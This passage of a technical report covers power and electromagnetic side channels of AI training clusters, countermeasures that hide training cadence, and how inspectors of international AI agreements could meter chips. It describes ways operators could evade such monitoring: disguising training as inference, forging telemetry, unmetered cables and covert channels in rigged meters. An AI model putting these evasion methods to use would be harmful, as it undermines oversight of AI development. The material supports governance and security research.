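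Independent noise on each chip is even less useful against a facility meter. Suppose 10,000 chips each add random fluctuations with a standard deviation of 100 watts. These mostly cancel out, so the total fluctuates by only about 10 kilowatts, while the synchronised training swing is still 2 megawatts. To hide the swing, the chips would have to coordinate their noise, and the extra work would use far more energy.

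### Masking and shuffling the arithmetic

Masking comes from cryptography and targets attacks on the weights. The chip splits each secret weight w into two random-looking parts, w − m and m, and chooses a new random m each time:

x · w = x · (w − m) + x · m

Suppose a chip uses 8-bit whole numbers, which wrap around to 0 after 255. If x = 9, w = 5 and the random number m = 200, then w is split into w − m, which wraps around to 61, and m. Multiplying each part by x gives 37 and 8 after wrapping around, and their sum is 45, the same as 9 × 5. The power draw of each multiplication depends on m, so an attacker who examines them one at a time learns nothing about w. Combining measurements of both usually takes many more traces.

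Splitting each value into parts at least doubles the number of multiplications. Steps such as ReLU add more work because the chip cannot simply apply them to each part separately. If multiplication dominated the computation, a 60-day training run would take about 120 days on the same hardware.

Masking is also difficult with the floating-point numbers used in training, because they don't wrap around and adding a large random number to a small weight loses some of the weight's digits. A 16-bit number near 8 can change only in steps of about 0.008, which would erase many of the small weights in a language model. Masked training would therefore need whole-number arithmetic or greater precision, and either would make training more expensive.

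Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order, so the attacker does not know which moment in a trace belongs to which weight. With 16 equally likely positions, the correlation at any one moment falls to about a sixteenth of its original value, and the attack needs roughly 256 times as many traces. An attacker who sums the signal from all 16 positions needs only about 16 times as many. On a GPU, a random order could also slow memory access, because fast software arranges its calculations to reuse data while it is still on the chip.

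Mohammadi and colleagues point out that varying inputs, compiler optimisations and hardware scheduling already make neural-network traces noisy and hard to predict. Because of this noise, and because deep layers are difficult to attack, full masking is hard to justify for a guarded training cluster. It makes more sense for a small device that an attacker can take home. Masking and shuffling also leave the number of layers and the step cadence largely visible.

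### Varying the training steps

An operator can hide the cadence without extra hardware by making the steps irregular. Kimpson and colleagues tested this in simulations with their line tracker and measured some of the overhead on an A100.

At one setting, random pauses hid the training run in 24 percent of five-minute recordings but made training take 159 percent longer. Longer pauses added 375 percent to the training time and hid the run in only 12 percent of recordings.

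Varying the amount of work in each step was more effective. The software processed a different number of microbatches before each optimiser update, which kept the chip busy but made learning less efficient. A common approximation for the progress from a step with B microbatches is

progress = B / (B + B_noise)

B_noise describes how much the gradients vary between microbatches. Kimpson and colleagues measured a value of about 14 for a language model with 30 million parameters. At that value, a step with 8 microbatches makes 36 percent of the maximum possible progress. A step with 64 makes 82 percent, which is just over twice the progress for eight times the computation.

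| Method | Recordings in which the run stayed hidden | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random pauses | 24% | 159% more time |
| Varying work, with longer steps on average | 55% | 267% more training data |
| Varying work, with the same average | 73% | 93% more training data |

Retuning the training settings lowered the last figure to 81 percent. Even this method hid only 13 percent of simulated runs from a monitor that combined recordings over a full day. The estimates of extra computing come from a very small model and may differ for a large one, but a cluster that needed 81 percent more computing would lose far more than one that bought batteries.

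### Does confidential computing cover physical signals?

Confidential computing isolates a customer's programs from the cloud provider's software and encrypts data that leaves the protected part of the machine. This blocks many ways of copying a model, but the GPU still computes on decrypted numbers, so its power draw, heat and radio emissions still depend on the computation.

Disabling power readings in this mode, as NVIDIA recommends, closes a software channel but does not affect a current probe on the supply cable or a meter on the rack. In a rented data centre, the provider usually controls both. For customers who need protection against physical measurement, an assurance that the provider's software cannot read the data is not enough. They should check that the vendor's threat model, which defines the attacks a product is meant to resist, explicitly covers such measurement.

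### Who can see the facility's records

Ordinary electricity bills reveal little about training steps. Parshall explains that a commercial meter samples voltage and current thousands of times a second but usually stores only the energy used in each 15-minute interval. These records show the average load and when a long run starts and ends. In 2025, about 85 percent of commercial meters in the United States were advanced models that can collect such records.

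Utilities could record much more. Some newer meters calculate power every second, and many relays on local distribution lines can report up to 60 times a second. According to Parshall, the main obstacles to recording more are configuration and communication links rather than sensors. An operator therefore needs to know which data the utility stores, how long it keeps them and who else can obtain them. Sacramento's municipal utility has given police lists of customers whose average load exceeded 3.8 kilowatts. Parshall notes that commercial customers in the United States have less legal protection from searches than households.

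Deleting raw measurements may not help if the utility keeps the kind of oscillation summary the NASPI study recommends, because the frequency in that summary would be the rate at which the run completes training steps. The utility could share only whether a site had exceeded its limits and keep the frequency for its own engineers.

A landlord can similarly give tenants 15-minute readings for billing and restrict access to more frequent rack data. Cooling records need the same restrictions, since flow and temperature show the load over minutes and hours. Publishing water use only as an annual total would hide the timing of individual runs, but it would also weaken public oversight of a shared resource. None of these rules stops outsiders from using satellites or installing their own sensors.

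The table compares the countermeasures at each measuring point. It leaves out heat because none of the technical countermeasures hides much of it, and filler work and power floors add to it.

| Measure | Software readings | Probe or antenna near the chip | Neighbour's socket | Facility or grid meter | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting software readings | Strong if complete | None | None | None | Customers lose energy data |
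| Filler work | Hides pauses | Hides pauses, not layers | Weakens cadence | Weakens cadence | Often 10% or more GPU energy; up to 5% slower |
| Power floor on the chip | Reduces swings | Reduces power swings; little effect on radio emissions expected | Reduces swings | Leaves swings of 10 to 20% of rated power | 10.5% more energy in simulation |
| Rack battery | None | None | Strong for short steps | Strong for short steps | About $0.35 per watt |
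| Battery at the grid connection | None | None | None | Protects only the grid side | Large battery and power electronics |
| Metal enclosure | None | Strong against distant antennas if well sealed | None | None | Not measured |
| Supply filter | None | None | Blocks high-frequency ripple | Little effect on cadence | Extra components |
| Independent noise on each chip | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Energy and computing time |
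| Masking | Protects weights | Protects weights | Does not hide load | None | At least twice the multiplications |
| Varying training steps | Disguises cadence | Layers remain visible | Disguises cadence | Partial | 81 to 267% more training data |
| Confidential computing | Only if it disables them | None | None | None | Not measured |
| Limits on facility records | None | None | None | Stops outsiders who rely on the records | Less public and tenant oversight |

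## Should the signal be hidden or used for inspection?

A developer may want to hide a power signal to keep a model's design and the schedule of its training runs from competitors and foreign governments. The inspector of an AI agreement may want to use the same signal as evidence of what the chips did that doesn't depend on the developer's word.

### How physical leakage ranks among the threats

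*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including side channels, bribing employees, tricking them into revealing passwords and exploiting software flaws. The 32 experts RAND interviewed about these methods generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but they disagreed widely about side channels. They also disagreed more about what states can do than about what weaker attackers can do.

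A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 methods of stealing design know-how. It reports that experts worried most about people, such as employees who give away secrets in conversation. They thought that even the weakest class of attacker, a person with limited professional experience, a few days and up to $1,000, could use exposed credentials. Shielding against emissions belongs to the top two of the study's five security levels. The lower of these addresses operations comparable to 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million, and the higher addresses 1,000 specialists working for years with $1 billion.

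The best reason to treat side channels as a minor threat to weights is the amount of data. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and RAND reports that many consider it infeasible to leak them all this way. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, which MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* applies to such leaks, gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information:

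C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the usable frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. With a band of 1,000 hertz and a signal as strong as the noise, C is 1,000 bits per second. Sending one terabyte at that rate would take about 250 years. A thief with a stolen password could copy the same amount over an ordinary 1-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

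This argument doesn't apply to small secrets. At 1,000 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a quarter of a second, although a real attack would be slower because the chip isn't programmed to transmit the key. RAND warns that attackers could use side channels to steal a key that decrypts the weights or gives access to them. A description of the architecture is also small, but that means an employee can also pass it on in a conversation.

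States have long used such methods. RAND describes how the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. Many national security experts told RAND that most well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. No such case against an AI cluster is known, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened, especially since a passive sensor leaves no trace in a computer's access logs.

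Security guidance has paid little attention to the problem. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified facilities. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes hardening AI chips against side-channel attacks as a critical but neglected area of research. NIST released a draft analysis of AI data-centre security in August 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

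For most developers, insiders, stolen credentials and unpatched software deserve attention first. Shielding a building achieves little if a bribed engineer can walk out with the design. A developer that expects to face a determined state should consider shielding before it builds, because shielding is hard to add to a finished building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may eventually need the highest levels of protection to start planning now for physical infrastructure and other measures that take years.

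### Proposals for sensors outside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules that concern thousands of chips running for months. One uses sensors outside the chips to record power, temperature or electromagnetic fields. These sensors can't confirm what a program produced, so inspectors would also rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.

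The inspectors would then check whether the declared work explains nearly all the time the chips were active. In the simplest version, power meters only have to show when each chip was running, and

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose an honest operator runs 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the operator achieves 40 percent utilisation, so it declares 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations. If the inspectors also assume 40 percent, the declared work accounts for every chip-hour. If they assume 50 percent, it accounts for only 8 million, and the operator appears to be hiding 2 million. If they assume too low a figure, a dishonest operator could run the declared work more efficiently than they think possible and use the spare chip-hours for undeclared work.

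Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what operators achieve in practice and helping inefficient operators improve. Inspectors could also estimate operations from energy, but the estimate would be imprecise because Kimpson and colleagues measured a wide range of energy per operation. A third option is to compare the detailed power pattern with the one expected from the declared work. An operator might defeat this by compressing the work into fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern.

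Because all these methods are imprecise, Baker and colleagues think they best suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. That tolerance will probably shrink as better algorithms do more with the same amount of computing.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that sensors alone could reliably distinguish training from inference. They suggest that a state could make training look like inference by slowing it by about 20 percent, which the state could easily tolerate. The figure is illustrative. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp later tested slowed training by more than that, and their best detector still caught nearly all of them, though a state could probably develop better disguises.

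Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors would record the power draw of approved work while they read the code. After that, they would need only the sensors, unless the work changed substantially. The access is risky because the code may reveal a model's architecture and weights, so the inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with their own government. They would also need a way to verify that the code they read is the code that is running.

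Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested this idea with sensors outside the chip. In Kimpson's own test on one GPU, the method worked when the reference recording was uncorrupted, but it could fail undetected when the recording was corrupted. Kimpson compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors compare each warhead with a template and the hard part is proving that the template is genuine.

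Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the network. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The slow links would be enough for text inference but not for exchanging gradients in a large training run. This requires no access to code. However, advances in training over slow connections could make this approach less effective, and the limits could also hamper permitted work with images or video.

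### An inspector's meter or the operator's telemetry

On-chip telemetry takes almost no effort to collect, but an inspector who relies on it has to trust the operator's software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* explains that a program with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. Confidential computing doesn't fully solve this, because NVIDIA doesn't design it to resist advanced physical attacks, and an operator who owns the chips has unlimited physical access to them.

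| | Inspector's own meter | On-chip telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector must trust | The meter and its installation | The chip, its firmware and the operator's software |
| Physical access | Needed for installation and checks | Not needed to collect readings |
| Ways to cheat | Bypass the meter or tamper with it | Forge, replay or suppress readings |
| Detail | Usually one signal, up to millions of readings a second | Several signals, up to tens of readings a second |
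| Equipment | From a few meters per site to one per chip | Already in the chip |

A separate meter makes false readings harder to produce, but inspectors then have to guard the building's wiring. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could run hidden power cables or an unmetered backup generator. They propose using tamper-evident enclosures, cameras and inspections, and comparing the meter's readings with the cooling equipment and the heat it removes.

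Meter placement affects cost and accuracy. A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, but inspectors then have to subtract the power used by cooling, networks and ordinary processors, which introduces error. Measuring each accelerator avoids this error but could require changes to the server's design and, across the industry, millions of sensors. One meter per rack is a compromise between the two.

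The operator also has reason to distrust the meter, which could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, and that operators scan the devices and take apart a random sample. The meters would have no internet connection. Inspectors would read the logs on site under supervision, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

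Using both sources would make cheating harder. An operator who replayed old telemetry would have to match it to the meter's energy readings, moment by moment. Gargiulo and Kulp also suggest combining an external probe with other signals, but they have not tested such a system against forged telemetry.

### What the inspector would learn

A meter good enough to check workloads may also reveal trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe clamps onto a GPU's power cable, where Maia and colleagues placed the magnetic sensor they used to reconstruct neural networks. Even the reduced sampling rate that was enough to identify workloads should be fast enough to distinguish a network's individual layers.

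One solution is to analyse the readings inside a sealed device and release only the result. Kimpson's probe collects about 16 million bits in each five-second window, while a yes-or-no answer on whether the readings match the declared work takes one bit. A rigged device could still use these answers as a covert channel. At one answer every five seconds, it could send out 17,280 bits a day, enough for dozens of encryption keys or a short description of an architecture. Allowing only one answer a day would limit the leak to one bit a day, but it would also delay any alarm.

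Baker and colleagues propose that the operator monitor both how much information leaves and what it contains. The operator of a compliant facility expects the answer to be "yes" almost every time, so an unusual sequence of answers would stand out. The computers that analyse the data need protection too. Baker and colleagues note that these computers could leak information through wires or radio waves, and that blocking radio waves may require a large metal enclosure.

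### Could slower readings protect the design?

A slow meter might show that training is taking place while revealing little about the architecture. This is an inference from separate results, because no study described here tested both detecting training and identifying the architecture on the same recordings.

The idea is plausible because the frequencies are far apart. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, training steps repeat about once a second and the model's blocks about 500 times a second. Averaging power readings over half a second leaves at most 0.13 percent of the faster power swing. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the same averaging leaves enough of the slower swing to detect undisguised training.

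The meter has to average its readings, not just take them less often. If it takes two instantaneous readings a second, each may fall at a slightly different point in the training step. Because the steps are nearly identical, an inspector could combine thousands of readings into a detailed picture of one step, as a sampling oscilloscope does. A filter built into the meter would prevent this, and the operator could check that the filter is there.

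Slow readings can still identify a familiar model. The Energon attack did this by comparing them with a collection of recordings. A new, secret design would not be in such a collection at first, but an inspector who kept years of recordings from one company could build such a collection. Slow readings also reveal much of a run's schedule, which a developer may consider as sensitive as the architecture.

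Slow meters protect privacy but provide weaker evidence. Other regular work can look like training in their readings, and an operator can hide training from them more easily by varying the training steps. An agreement could therefore use slow meters all the time and allow a detailed probe only after an alarm or on a small random sample of chips. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

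A complete shutdown is much easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a data centre's power draw and backup generation to confirm that its chips are off. Hourly averages would be enough and would reveal nothing about a model's design.

### When power smoothing gets in the way

A utility may require a data centre to smooth its power draw for reasons unrelated to secrecy. If batteries hide the regular power swings caused by training, an inspector at the grid connection can't take a steady power draw as evidence that no training is happening. The inspector can't treat the batteries as a sign of cheating either.

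If batteries smooth the power draw, the inspector can move the meter to the cable between the battery and the racks, where the swings remain. If the batteries sit beside individual racks, each rack needs its own meter. The meters could still average their readings over half a second, so moving them closer need not reveal the model's layers.

Filler work causes more trouble because it runs on the chip itself, so a power meter will pick it up anywhere on the supply cable. Filler is also real arithmetic, so if training leaves a chip idle for 30 percent of each step and filler occupies that time, the inspector has to establish that the extra operations are pointless. An operator could label undeclared work as filler, although work done in pauses of a fraction of a second would probably run inefficiently and would have to share the chip's memory with the training run.

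An agreement could require operators to declare their filler program, so that inspectors could rerun it and account for its computation. It could instead require batteries, which cost more to install but add no unexplained computation. No published study has tested either approach, and the choice would have to suit the utility as well as the inspectors.
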